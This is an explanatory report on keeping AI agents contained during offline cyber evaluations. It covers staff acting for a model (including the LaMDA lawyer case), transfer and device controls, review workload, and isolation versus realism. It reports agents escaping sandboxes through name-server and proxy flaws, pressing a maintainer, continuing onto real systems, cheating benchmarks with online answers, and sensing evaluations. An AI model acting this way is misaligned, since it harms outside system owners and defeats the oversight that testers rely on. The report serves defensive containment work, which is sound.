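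The results carry over only weakly to exercise staff. Moving someone's opinion on a policy, or getting a few pence of a bonus, is far easier than getting a trained employee to break a rule and risk their job. The participants were online volunteers talking to strangers, while staff know they are dealing with a model and may have been warned about it. The researchers also instructed the AI to persuade, which exercise organisers would not normally do. An agent may still try without being told to, as Mythos 5 did in July when it pressed a software maintainer to accept its code. The study is therefore good evidence that current models can persuade people, but it can't show how often a model would try to persuade staff or how often it would succeed.

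Older evidence on this question is much weaker. In the AI-box role-plays that the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky began in 2002, some volunteers playing a guard agreed to release a person playing a confined AI. But there were only a handful of games, the players kept the conversations secret, and the guards knew that no real AI could get out.

### Attachment and the lawyer for LaMDA

The best-documented case of an employee acting for a model is that of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, though it did not involve a sandbox. In 2022 Google assigned him to check its unreleased chatbot, LaMDA, for prejudice. He said he then had further conversations with it for his own "personal edification" (Michigan Public, 2022). He came to believe that LaMDA was sentient. *How Blake Lemoine Stuck Up for His Friend, the Machine* (Guterl, 2022) reports that he described the two of them as friends.

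Lemoine said that LaMDA asked him to get it a lawyer. *Google's suspended AI engineer corrects the record* (Lodewick, 2022) reports that he invited one to his house to talk to the chatbot. He said that LaMDA then chose to hire the lawyer, and that he himself was "just the catalyst". He also said that Google sent a cease-and-desist letter after the lawyer began making filings for LaMDA, but Google denied sending it. Lemoine said the lawyer later backed off for fear of losing his licence.

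Google put Lemoine on paid leave in June for reasons that included leaking confidential information and trying to hire the lawyer (Kahn, 2022, *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*). It fired him in July for breaking its employment and data security policies, and called his claims about LaMDA "wholly unfounded" (CNN, 2022).

Lemoine had thought about his actions, telling reporters that every person is entitled to representation and that a person need not be human. But as an engineer testing a company's chatbot, he had no authority to find it a lawyer or publish its conversations. CNN also reports that he shared a document of his exchanges with Google's top executives. If he had stopped there, he would have been raising a concern with people who could decide what to do about it.

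Lemoine invited the lawyer into his own home, yet he described the hiring as LaMDA's decision and himself as a catalyst. That kind of description would also be a warning sign in an exercise. An operator who says "the model needed it" when asked about an unexplained file transfer is likewise attributing their own action to the model.

Lemoine's case shows that staff can come to act on a model's behalf, but not how often they do. Much of the account comes from Lemoine himself, and few people share his beliefs about LaMDA. Attachment in an exercise would probably be milder. For example, a team might be reluctant to end the run of an agent it has worked with for days. LaMDA was much less capable than the models of 2026, so a model evidently does not have to be very advanced for someone to act on its behalf.

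### Does expertise protect exercise staff?

None of these studies tested people running a contained exercise, so their percentages don't estimate how often exercise staff would act for a model. The approval study comes closest because its testers did nearly the same job as an operator who approves an agent's commands. The medical and aviation studies are useful mainly for showing what makes trained people more or less likely to follow bad advice.

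Romeo and Conti conclude that professional experience is the most important protection against automation bias, though an incomplete one. They review a study by Bond and colleagues in which 30 doctors read electrocardiograms, some with a wrong automated diagnosis attached. When the diagnosis was wrong, accuracy fell from about 85% to 42% among doctors specialising in cardiology, and from 86% to 27% among the others.

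Exercise staff, such as network engineers, may be able to judge a firewall rule but know little about how language models fail. Romeo and Conti's review includes work by Horowitz and Kahn in which people with moderate knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with extensive knowledge had the most balanced judgement. Many security staff who have used a chatbot for a year or two probably belong in the moderate group.

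Staff who say they don't trust the model may still act on what it writes, particularly when they are busy. Gaube and colleagues found that radiologists rated advice labelled as coming from an AI as lower in quality, but relied on it anyway. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* reports that people are least likely to catch a system's errors when it has generally been reliable, they have several tasks at once and they are at the end of a shift. The last hours of a two-day exercise could easily meet all these conditions.

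Adding a second operator may not help much, because someone who watches the same screen and trusts the same tool may just agree with the first. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which crews were as prone to automation bias as people working alone. Participants did better when the researchers had told them about automation bias and encouraged them to verify the system's output.

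## Which controls keep staff from acting for the model?

To act for the model, a person has to see its request, be able to carry it out outside the exercise, and do so without a proper decision. Organisers can make this much harder by splitting the work. The operator who reads the model's output has no connected device, a transfer officer moves files but doesn't work with the model, and only exercise control can grant an exception. Most of the detailed rules come from penetration testing, in which testers attack an organisation's systems with its permission, and from the handling of classified data.

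### Rules of engagement for the model's output

Penetration testers work under rules of engagement, a document that authorises them to do things the organisation normally forbids. In its 2008 guide to security testing, NIST recommends settling the scope of the test, who may carry it out, how they handle sensitive data and what they do in an incident. The document should name both permitted and off-limits systems and state prohibited activities unambiguously. Testers may depart from it only with specific permission, normally in writing, from the person who signed it or the person in command.

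An exercise with a model needs the same document, plus a page on what staff may do with the model's output. The page might look like this:

| The model's output | What an operator may do alone | What exercise control decides |
|---|---|---|
| Advice about the practice network | Follow it inside the range, if it fits the team's task | Whether to use it on any other network |
| A command for a machine | Run it, if the machine is on the target list | Whether to add a machine to the list |
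| A request for outside information | Point the model to a prepared reference pack | Whether to add anything to the pack |
| A file or script | Read it, or run it inside the range | Whether it may leave |
| A link to an outside site | Record it as text | Whether anyone may open it |
| A request for looser limits | Log it | Whether the exercise needs the change |

Operators have a lot of freedom inside the range, often because they are there to try out the model's advice, but rules at the boundary need strict wording. "Do not open links from the model on any device" is a better rule than "be careful with links", which leaves the decision to a tired operator. A clear rule also lets operators refuse a request without having to win an argument with the model.

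### Who reads, who carries and who decides

The US Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) sets rules for contractors' classified systems. Its *Assessment and Authorization Manual* (2020) requires a trained "data transfer agent", appointed in writing, for every movement of files between systems, and recommends appointing as few of these agents as possible. Three people must sign DCSA's *Data Transfer Agent (DTA) Authorization Form* (2020) to appoint an agent. A manager requests the appointment, the agent accepts responsibility, and a security officer certifies that the agent knows the risks and procedures. The manager also agrees to have staff move data off a classified system "only when absolutely necessary".

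A transfer officer in an exercise can have the same job. The officer should see the file and a reason for the transfer in the operator's own words, but not the model's argument for it. This exposes fewer people to the model's arguments, which can be persuasive. But some problems are visible only in the full conversation, so reviewers can ask for the transcript after they have written down a first opinion.

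Exercise control can authorize exceptions but should not carry them out. Each exception should name the run, the action and the expiry time, since a limit loosened for one run can easily stay loose for the next. Apart from automatic stops, only exercise control ends or restarts a run. Uneasy operators can always stop answering the agent and call for a decision, and they shouldn't need proof that something is wrong.

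A small team can control outgoing transfers with three people. The operator requests each transfer, and the transfer officer and a member of exercise control must both approve it. With fewer people, the simplest rule is to allow no transfers out until the exercise is over.

### Phones, drives and the door

Personal phones, smartwatches, laptops and removable drives should stay outside the room, because a ban on outside lookups is hard to enforce when everyone has a phone. Organisers can remove most of the excuses for bringing devices in by providing lockers, a wall clock and a landline that families can ring in an emergency. Some people need a connected medical device, and exercise control should decide how to handle those cases before the first day.

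Department of the Air Force (2025) guidance requires US commanders to set up random inspections, at least once a quarter, of people entering and leaving rooms that hold a lot of classified information. Inspectors look for prohibited devices and check that anyone removing material has permission. A quarterly inspection would probably miss a two-day exercise, so organisers would need to check people at every entry, or at least several times a day. The Air Force also has a lawyer review its procedures, which seems wise for anyone planning to search staff or guests.

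The transfer officer keeps the only drives in the room, numbered and in sealed packets. A drive used to bring files in should be write-protected so that it can't be used to carry anything out, and DCSA has staff test this by trying to write to it. If the write succeeds, they have to treat the drive as containing data from the more secret system, even if nobody meant to copy any.

These rules are hard to apply when participants join remotely. For example, teams connected to Defence Cyber Marvel over VPN, and an organiser in Singapore can't lock away a phone in another country. Each remote site would need its own supervisor, or the organisers would have to assume that participants can look things up. That may be acceptable in training, but it weakens an evaluation considerably.

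### Moving a file out

Organisers should agree the transfer procedure before the exercise, when nobody is waiting for a file. GCSB (2025), New Zealand's signals intelligence agency, requires government agencies to use procedures approved by the authority that accredits their classified systems. Combining DCSA's rules with Australian Signals Directorate's *Guidelines for data transfers* (2026) gives a sequence that an exercise could follow:

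1. **Request.** The operator logs the file, its destination and the reason somebody there needs it. "The model recommended it" is not a reason.
2. **Format.** The transfer officer puts the file in an empty folder, so that nothing else travels with it, and converts it to a permitted format. DCSA allows plain text, web pages and three image formats. It has staff export spreadsheets and databases as text.
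3. **Inspection.** The transfer officer and someone who knows the subject go through the whole file, including comments, tracked changes, headers, footers and the file's name. They also search the text for keywords, such as real people's names, network addresses and passwords.
4. **Second approval.** Another authorised person reviews the file and approves or refuses the transfer. If anyone finds a problem, the file goes into quarantine until exercise control decides what to do with it.
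5. **Copying.** With both people present, the transfer officer copies the approved file to a new drive and write-protects it. They confirm that the drive holds nothing else and that the copy matches the original, then label it.
6. **Record.** The log shows who asked, who approved, what moved, from where to where, when, how and why. It also gives the number of copies.

Staff have to inspect presentations in the original program before converting slides to images, because a slide may have text hidden behind a picture, and conversion merges the layers so that staff can no longer remove the text. Under DCSA's procedure for Unix systems, reviewers must also assume that any unintelligible data is classified. This rule is useful for a model's output, because a long string of seemingly meaningless characters may be an encoded file.

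DCSA requires two authorised people to be physically present throughout any transfer to a system with a lower classification. This makes it difficult for one person to transfer something unnoticed, but the second person may simply agree with the first. The second person should therefore read the file and write down a decision before hearing the first person's opinion.

For data leaving SECRET and TOP SECRET systems, the Australian Signals Directorate also requires a digital signature from a trustworthy source authorised by the chief information security officer. If someone edits the file after it is approved and signed, the signature no longer matches, and the people copying the file can see that it needs a new review.

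A model can easily produce a 200-page report, and a page limit is a better way to keep the review manageable than reading only a sample of the pages. *Trusted download*, an older US procedure, allowed reviewers to check as little as 20% of a large printed document. If one page contains a problem and reviewers read a random fifth of the pages, they will miss it four times out of five. DCSA's procedure for electronic files requires a review of every file.

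Printing is a good alternative to electronic transfer for a short report. DCSA treats it separately because paper has none of the vulnerabilities of a drive, though an expert still has to review the pages. Paper can't carry hidden files or tracked changes, but someone can still type a printed command into a computer, so the rules on what people do with the content apply.

The Australian Signals Directorate wants staff to check at least part of the transfer log every month, and the whole log for the most secret systems. During a short exercise, staff need to check the log every evening. Someone who was not involved in the transfers can compare it with the numbered drives and ask about any that are missing.

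### Why code and links need stricter handling

The official rules exist mainly to keep secrets in, which leaves a serious gap for code written by a model. DCSA bars staff from transferring executable programs but lets them review source code as plain text, move it and turn it back into a program on the other side. This makes sense for catching secrets hidden in a file, because a person can read source code much more easily than a finished program, but the greater danger with a model's code is what happens when someone runs it.

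DCSA's limits on file formats don't help much here, because its examples of plain text include .bat files, scripts that Windows runs when someone double-clicks them. It also permits web pages, which can contain links and scripts. A file could pass every check for secret content and still damage the machine that opens it.

Code can run without anyone deciding to run it, whereas a plain report has no effect until a reader acts on it. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude breached three companies during security tests* (2026) reports that the security company that ran Mythos 5's malicious package had a scanner that routinely installed new packages to analyse them. Anthropic believes the scanner treated these packages as safe to install. The same can happen at an ordinary office, which has less experience with malicious packages than a security company.

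Links carry similar risks. Opening one contacts an outside server, and the address can carry data to that server because the text after the site's name can be almost anything. The page may also change after a reviewer has looked at it.

The safest rule is that generated code stays inside the air-gapped environment. Staff can still report a flaw the model finds in a product by describing it in words, and an engineer outside can write a separate test for it. If the code has to leave, for example because the product's maker needs it to repair the flaw, a programmer who can explain every line should check any packages and addresses it refers to before approving it. Staff should then send it as a text file that won't run by accident, with a warning label, to someone who will open it on an isolated machine.

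A report should leave out links or show them as text that can't be clicked. Readers can usually find a source from its title.

Even in a plain report, reviewers should treat any command the reader is told to run as code. Text in the report might manipulate an AI assistant that summarises incoming documents at the destination, so reviewers need to know who, or what, will read the file. The receiving organisation should also run its own checks, because every file that leaves the exercise enters another system. The Australian Signals Directorate has staff scan anything they import manually for malicious and active content.

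### A request for a default password

Suppose an agent is attacking a simulated factory in an offline evaluation. It finds a control panel's login page, and its output includes a request that the operator look up the panel's default password on the manufacturer's public support site. The information is public and the search would take a minute, so many helpful people would do it.

An operator with no phone or browser might still know the password, since many engineers remember the common ones. Device rules can't stop people from answering from memory, so the rules of engagement have to cover what operators tell the model as well as what they look up.

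The operator logs the run number, the time and the exact wording of the request, and sends the entry to exercise control. The agent can wait or work on something else. Exercise control's next step depends on the purpose of the exercise.

In an evaluation of what the model can do alone, exercise control refuses the agent's requests for help. The operator replies that no outside information is available and that the agent should continue with what it has. The wording is the same in every run because an improvised answer can give something away. If the agent asks for the control panel's password, for example, "You won't need that" would reveal that the panel is a dead end. If the agent then fails because it lacks the password, the failure is a valid result.

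In a training exercise, the answer may already be in the reference pack, a collection of documents that staff saved and checked beforehand. The operator tells the agent which manual to open and records that the answer came from the pack. All teams have the same pack, so the answer doesn't give any team an advantage.

If the manual is missing and exercise control decides the training needs it, someone outside can fetch it for the next break. That person should download the whole manual instead of searching for the password, because a narrow search reveals more about the exercise. The manual then goes through the inbound checks and into every team's pack. An evaluator should wait until a new set of runs to add the manual, because the earlier runs didn't have it.

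The agent may repeat the request in different words or claim that exercise control has already agreed. The operator logs each repeat under the original entry and sends the same reply. Only a message from exercise control through its usual channel counts as permission, so the operator never has to judge whether the agent's claim is true.

### Six hours of review a day

Procedures like this can fail simply because there is too much to review. If six operators each log 20 requests a day, and each request takes exercise control three minutes:

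6 × 20 × 3 = 360 minutes, or 6 hours

One reviewer could just about do this in an eight-hour day, but requests don't arrive evenly. A standard formula from queueing theory gives a rough idea of the delay. Let *λ* be the number of requests that arrive per hour and *μ* the number a reviewer can handle per hour. If requests arrive at random and some take much longer than others:

average wait in hours = (*λ* ÷ *μ*) ÷ (*μ* − *λ*)

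Here *λ* is 15 and *μ* is 20, so the average wait is 0.75 ÷ 5 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes. The table shows how quickly this changes.

| Requests per day | Review time | Average wait before review starts |
|---|---|---|
| 144 (24 per operator) | 7 hours 12 minutes | 27 minutes |
| 120 (20 per operator) | 6 hours | 9 minutes |
| 60 (10 per operator) | 3 hours | Just under 2 minutes |

A 20% increase in requests triples the wait. Long waits are a containment problem because an operator who has waited half an hour has a good reason to look for a way around the procedure.

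If one request in ten is to send a file out, and each transfer takes two people 15 minutes, the 12 outbound transfers add six hours of staff time. That brings the total to 12 hours a day, which is too much for one person and a fairly full day for two.

The best remedy is fewer requests. A good reference pack helps most, and organisers can build one by collecting everything the agents asked for in a rehearsal. If the pack answers 60% of requests without a review, the remaining 48 take about two hours and 24 minutes to review. Exercise control can also write standing answers to common requests and limit outgoing files to two fixed times a day. Fixed times also stop people from presenting a transfer as urgent, except in a real emergency.

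Automation can take over some of the checking. DCSA calls automated review tools a best practice compared with manual checklists. *DISA Citadel receives cross-domain solution authorization, extends software transfer capability to customers* (Mohseni, 2025) describes how the US Defense Information Systems Agency is moving away from "cumbersome" manual transfers on CDs. The agency approved a cross-domain solution, a system that passes data between classified and unclassified networks under fixed rules. *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance* (Digital Watch) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre also wants to make such technology simpler to adopt.

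In an exercise, software is well suited to checking formats and searching for keywords, but a permanent automated link would remove the air gap. No filter can decide whether there is a good reason in the exercise to carry out a request in the model's output, so people should keep making that decision.

Reviewers need regular breaks to limit approval fatigue. Splitting the 120 requests among three reviewers would also help, since each would see only 40. Operators should also rotate from time to time, so that nobody spends days with the same agent and becomes reluctant to end its run. With a written handover, the next operator doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary of what exercise control has allowed.

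Staff also need to be able to admit mistakes. If an operator looks something up and reports it at once, the evaluator can mark that run as assisted and keep the rest of the results, but a concealed lookup leaves an undetected error in the score. Official rules can discourage such reports. The Australian Signals Directorate holds people accountable for every transfer they make, and DCSA's user agreement lists dismissal among the possible consequences of breaking the rules. Organisers can promise not to discipline staff for mistakes they report promptly, while warning that deliberate or concealed breaches may still lead to discipline.

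### Briefing and debriefing

DCSA has ordinary users of a classified system sign a form with 23 rules, and administrators sign one with 27. Few participants would remember that many in a busy exercise. A briefing of about half an hour can cover the one-page rules, the people to call and the reasons for the restrictions, and staff can refer to the full version when they need it. Organisers should tell staff that the model may be wrong about its own permissions, warn them about automation bias and encourage them to check what the model writes.

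Practice is probably more useful than a longer talk. Each operator can receive a few plausible requests from a mock agent, such as the one for the default password, then log them and send the fixed reply. The transfer officer and second reviewer can run the whole outbound procedure on a file with a hidden problem. This also shows organisers how long a review really takes, which may be well over three minutes.

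NIST recommends that penetration testers reread their rules during a test, particularly before riskier work. It suggests weekly meetings for a month-long test and daily reports while testers are actively attacking systems. In a two-day exercise, a ten-minute review of the rules at the start of each shift would serve the same purpose. Exercise control can use the review to announce any exceptions and withdraw those that have expired.

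The debriefing should start before people collect their phones. Staff account for every numbered drive and go through the log, including requests that exercise control refused. Someone then asks each operator privately whether they did anything for the model that isn't in the log, because people are more likely to answer honestly alone than in front of the whole team.

Staff also remember what they saw after they leave. An engineer who saw the model write a clever script may want to try it at work the next morning. The debriefing should explain that the rules on generated code still apply and how to request an approved copy. A second conversation a week or two later can identify anything staff did after they left.

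### Which controls have been tried with AI?

Human approval of an agent's actions is the control with the most direct evidence, but the results are poor. Most testers in Anthropic's approval study let a dangerous command through. Approval is still part of the main official advice on agents, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), which the cyber security agencies of five countries published in May 2026. Digital Watch's *Agentic AI risks outlined in joint cyber agency guidance* reports that the agencies want to keep human approval for high-impact actions. CISA (2026), which co-wrote the advice, also lists limits on agents' access and continuous monitoring among the recommendations. These precautions are sensible for an organisation adopting agents, but they are not specific to staff in a contained exercise.

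Requiring human approval only for high-impact actions may work better than requiring it for every action, because reviewers see fewer requests. Anthropic's study didn't test this directly, but its results are consistent with it.

Rules of engagement come from penetration testing, while transfer officers, two-person transfers and device bans come from the protection of classified information. Their long use in those fields shows that organisations can operate them, but not that they stop people from acting for a model. Unlike a spy or a careless employee, a model can make hundreds of reasonable requests a day. There seems to be no published trial of any of these controls with staff who supervise a language model.

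The changes that followed this year's incidents mostly addressed problems other than staff acting for the model. Financial Express' *How Anthropic's Claude AI 'gained unauthorised access' to 3 organisations* reports that Anthropic planned stronger monitoring of test environments and tighter oversight of outside testers. AISI also changed its network controls and monitoring. In these cases, the agents had reached the internet without an employee's help.

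Organisers can test the borrowed controls in a small rehearsal. Exercise control adds five improper requests to the real ones that each of six operators handles, without telling the operators which they are, and counts how many get through. If the operators stop all 30, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 10%, even if each request counts as an independent trial. Such a rehearsal can therefore expose a bad procedure, but showing that a procedure is reliable would take several hundred planted requests.

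## Does isolation make the test less realistic?

Isolation can make a test less realistic, because real attackers use the internet. How much realism the test loses depends mainly on what the testers put inside the boundary to replace the internet.

### What a sealed test can miss

An attacker who meets an unfamiliar control panel can download its manual, search for known flaws and find a tool that exploits one. They can also look up the company's employees or ask other people for help. A model in a sealed sandbox has only its training and whatever the testers have put on the machines. If it fails because it lacks the manual, the testers may conclude that it can't attack this kind of equipment, even though a criminal with the same model and an internet connection might quickly succeed.

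Underestimating a model's abilities could be serious, because developers and governments use these tests to judge how dangerous it is. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a test can prove that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one. A capable model may fail a test because it has no internet access, and the public bears most of the risk if testers underestimate it.

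Until July, AISI gave agents internet access in its cyber ranges to match the tools a real attacker would have. AISI described this as common practice in evaluations of leading models.

The objection matters less in training, because a blue team can still learn a lot from an opponent slightly weaker than a real attacker.

### When the answer is online

Internet access also introduces measurement error, because an agent may find a published solution instead of solving the task. Evaluators often reuse challenges from past competitions, and contestants tend to publish their solutions.

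In 2025 CAISI used a tool based on language models to search its own logs for cheating, and people checked each successful case. On Cybench, a set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges from past competitions, the search found three cases in which OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a challenge with a flag or walkthrough from the internet, and one in which the older o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix old bugs in public software, o3 twice looked up a newer version of the code that already contained the fix.

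Two cases of successful cheating in 498 SWE-bench tasks would raise o3's score by only 0.4 percentage points. Three in 40 could raise a Cybench score by up to 7.5 points, or less if the model attempted each challenge several times. CAISI says that successful cheating appeared relatively rare on most of its benchmarks, but that attempts were much more common and its tool may have missed some cases.

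Others have found larger effects. CAISI reports that when the evaluator Scale AI blocked access to Hugging Face, where many benchmarks are stored, models' performance fell by about 15%. Part of that drop could come from losing access to legitimate material on the site.

AISI published its own figures in July 2026. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives cheating rates in cyber evaluations from 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4. According to CyberScoop, AISI counted any out-of-scope or forbidden shortcut as cheating, including attacks on unrelated systems, so the rates don't measure how much cheating isolation would prevent.

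AISI found no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. In CAISI's logs, however, only two models successfully used online answers on Cybench, and both were among the more capable. Both findings could be right if stronger models try to cheat about as often as weaker ones but succeed more often.

Agents can still take other shortcuts when the internet is blocked. CAISI found that agents had got one Cybench flag from a configuration file accidentally left accessible to them.

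Testers can correct both kinds of error to some extent. If an agent succeeds with internet access, they can read the transcript to see whether it looked up the answer. If it fails in a sealed test, they can check what it tried to download, add the missing manual and run the task again, still offline. The second run shows whether isolation caused the failure.

### Local copies of documentation and software

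Testers can replace much of the internet with a local mirror server that holds packages and documentation, which are fairly easy to copy. CAISI found that its agents most often used the internet to install software packages. On cyber tasks, agents also consulted documentation and "cheat sheets", and used FactorDB, a public database of factorised numbers that helps with some cryptography puzzles. Testers could replace FactorDB with a program that factorises numbers, although that may be much slower.

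Local copies work well for ordinary technical tasks, such as installing a familiar tool or reading its manual. They miss anything newer than the last update and any unusual tool that nobody thought to include. They also remove most of the need to search. If the server holds only one manual, the agent can guess which product matters, whereas a real attacker has to work that out. Testers can reduce this hint by copying whole collections instead of choosing pages for each task.

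An offline package server can still contain the answer to a task. One way o3 got newer code was by installing the latest version of the library it was supposed to repair. A local server with that version would have allowed the same shortcut offline. For tasks based on old bugs, the server should hold only versions from before the repair.

### A simulated internet

A simulated internet goes further by imitating the sites themselves. When the agent requests a website, the exercise's name server returns the address of a local machine, which serves a saved copy of the page. A local search engine lets the agent search the saved pages. The testers can also issue their own security certificates and configure the sandbox to trust them, so encrypted connections work as usual.

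OpenAI has built a very large "offline world" for training. ETV Bharat's *After A String Of Rogue AI Incidents* (2026) quotes the company describing it as a cached version of the web in which models learn to browse, search and use applications.

Saved pages let an agent read a site but barely interact with it. The agent can't open an account, get an answer from a stranger or find that an administrator has blocked it. Testers can build working imitations of some services, such as a package registry where a malicious upload harms nobody. But each one takes work to build and maintain, and staff or another model must play its users.

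If the target is invented, a simulated internet can be more realistic than the live one. A fictional company has no website, staff profiles or leaked passwords online, so an agent that searches for it there will find nothing, or a real organisation with the same name, as happened in Irregular's tests. On a simulated internet, testers can create everything an attacker would expect to find.

They can also measure behaviour that would be unacceptable on real sites. For example, AISI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than previous OpenAI models.

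However, the simulation doesn't contain the agent by itself. On 20 September a model found a way out of OpenAI's offline world through a mistake in the name-server settings. The network therefore has to block outside connections even if the simulated internet fails.

### Replica networks with defenders

Cyber tests are unrealistic in some ways that internet access would not fix. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that a typical capture-the-flag challenge has at most a handful of containers, usually running Linux and all visible to one another. A real attacker has to explore a company network with several operating systems, internal firewalls and many dead ends, without being noticed. Few challenges include good defensive monitoring, although Ghanem would probably check first whether a model can evade it.

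To reproduce them, AISI ran many virtual machines on dedicated servers. This let its designers choose the operating systems, control which machines could communicate and install monitoring tools. They could also spread clues around the network, such as a document on one machine that describes another part of the system. Ghanem says it is hard to produce such a coherent story with software that assembles ranges automatically.

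Even these replicas leave out part of an attack. When Ghanem spoke, the attacker in AISI's ranges started with initial access, so the ranges didn't test whether a model could trick an employee into handing over a password. Monitoring software shows whether an agent would set off an alarm, but it doesn't investigate or change plans as human defenders would. A live exercise includes human defenders but isn't repeatable. A new replica may also be tidier than a real network, where forgotten machines and old accounts build up over many years.

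### When a real system looks like the replica

Testers have good reason to make a replica network convincing, because a model that recognises it as fake might behave better than it would elsewhere, or deliberately perform badly. Apollo Research (2026) warns that recent models have shown awareness of being evaluated, which could make the results less reliable.

But a convincing replica makes it harder for a model to recognise a real system as out of bounds. If a model's exercises contain believable companies and login pages, finding another believable company is weak evidence that the exercise has ended. Herald Business' *AI agents met on the real internet* reports that during AISI's July test, Mythos 5 at first wrote that the entire internet might be simulated. It later decided that GitHub was probably real, because the services responded as real ones would, but carried on.

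Training on a simulated internet could make this worse if a model learns that its actions on websites never affect anyone. This is conjecture, but developers who train models this way should test for it.

Instructions can help by setting limits that apply whether or not a system is real. The prompt can list the addresses the agent may attack, forbid all others even if they look simulated, and tell the agent to stop and report if it reaches a forbidden one. The agent then doesn't have to work out whether it is in a test. The prompts in Anthropic's July incidents set no such limits.

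The rules also have to allow legitimate work. CAISI found that its prompt for CVE-Bench, a test of exploiting known flaws, was too strict because it forbade agents to look up any additional information about the flaw. CAISI thought agents could reasonably download the target's source code, as human researchers often do. The new prompt allows this but bans published analyses and attack code. Improved prompts also reduced false alarms from CAISI's transcript-review tool.

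Clear instructions prevent honest misunderstandings. They also make comparisons fairer, because a model no longer loses points for respecting a limit that was never stated while another ignores it. But they can't restrain a model that understands the rules and breaks them anyway, as Mythos 5 may have done. CAISI therefore advises evaluators to check the transcripts and discard or fail any run in which the model broke the rules. This keeps the scores valid, but it happens after the run, too late to protect the owner of any outside machine the model reached.

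### What realistic isolation costs

Skilled staff are one of the main costs. Ghanem thinks there are few good ranges partly because the people who could build them are busy defending real networks, which he thinks is probably a good thing.

Checking and tightening the barriers also takes a lot of computing power and staff time. According to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, OpenAI's agents used hundreds of billions of tokens trying to break the company's containment. AISI needed several teams, a national agency's help and about two months to tighten its controls.

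Small evaluators are likely to have the most trouble building realistic isolated ranges. Designing one takes about as much work for ten tests as for ten thousand, and a university group can't expect a national agency to help secure it. Such a group may be tempted to keep an unsafe connection or to use only simple challenges. If it gives up cyber testing, the public will have fewer independent checks on what developers say about their models.

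Shared tools can reduce the burden. CAISI points out that AISI's free Inspect software can already limit agents to chosen domains. It also wants benchmark designers to specify what internet access an agent should have. CAISI had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without, and it discovered the difference only by reading their transcripts. Designers could also supply an offline bundle of packages and documentation with each benchmark, so that evaluators don't each have to assemble one.

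A full air gap costs more. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks air-gapping AI data centres would require stationing research teams at sites around the world. He doubts the extra security would justify the expense. His objection is strongest for training, which occupies whole data centres. A single cyber evaluation needs much less equipment, and a few staff could travel to it.

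### Air gaps or approved destinations?

After the attack on Hugging Face, some security experts called for full air gaps. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, global cybersecurity lead at the consulting company Accenture. Sidhu argues that air-gapping is no longer optional, because agents will look for vulnerabilities that let them move to the next layer. Andrew Scott of the security company Todyl says testers should "definitely" consider air-gapping.

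OpenAI's later tests support their concern. The company had removed many outside connections but kept some for metrics, logging and authentication. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI's test agents found vulnerabilities in almost all of these services that gave them limited forms of internet access. OpenAI says the agents found no route they could easily exploit while hiding from its monitors. This result is reassuring only if the monitors also work against stronger models. The company has since fixed the flaws and tightened its network rules, but TechCentral.ie reports that it still considers complete isolation unfeasible because some monitoring and testing need outside connections.

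Others prefer to increase access in stages. Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* describes a proposal by the commentator Ava Callegari, who argues that an overly closed environment may hide relevant capabilities. Testing would start on simulated networks with invented targets, then move to monitored environments with approved destinations and decoy data. Agents would reach outside systems only in exceptional cases, with an explicit list of destinations and human approval.

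Government testers are closer to this position. CAISI runs its coding evaluations fully offline but lets agents in cyber evaluations install packages and visit listed domains. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for an evaluation, instead of granting it by default.

Both camps could accept Callegari's first stage, which testers can run inside an air gap. They disagree over whether the most capable models should be allowed to connect to any approved destinations. The case for an air gap is stronger here, because OpenAI's models escaped in July through a flaw in a package proxy, a kind of service an allowlist normally permits. For models that can find such flaws, testers should copy packages in by hand. An allowlist seems reasonable for weaker models, provided someone reviews the decision whenever a stronger model arrives.

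Lack of realism is a good argument against an empty sandbox, but a much weaker one against a well-stocked air-gapped network. Some parts of a real attack, such as deceiving an employee or getting malicious code into a public project, need strangers. Testers have no right to try these on people who haven't agreed to take part, so they have to accept an imperfect simulation.

By mid-November 2026, no major tester appeared to have announced a return to open internet access. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI will keep frontier model training offline until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would be. OpenAI also considers the live internet unnecessary for most evaluation. TechCentral.ie reports that Anthropic recently disabled live web access for its internal evaluations.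 AISI's blog listed no post announcing restored access, but AISI's new rule would let staff approve a connection for a particular test without announcing it.
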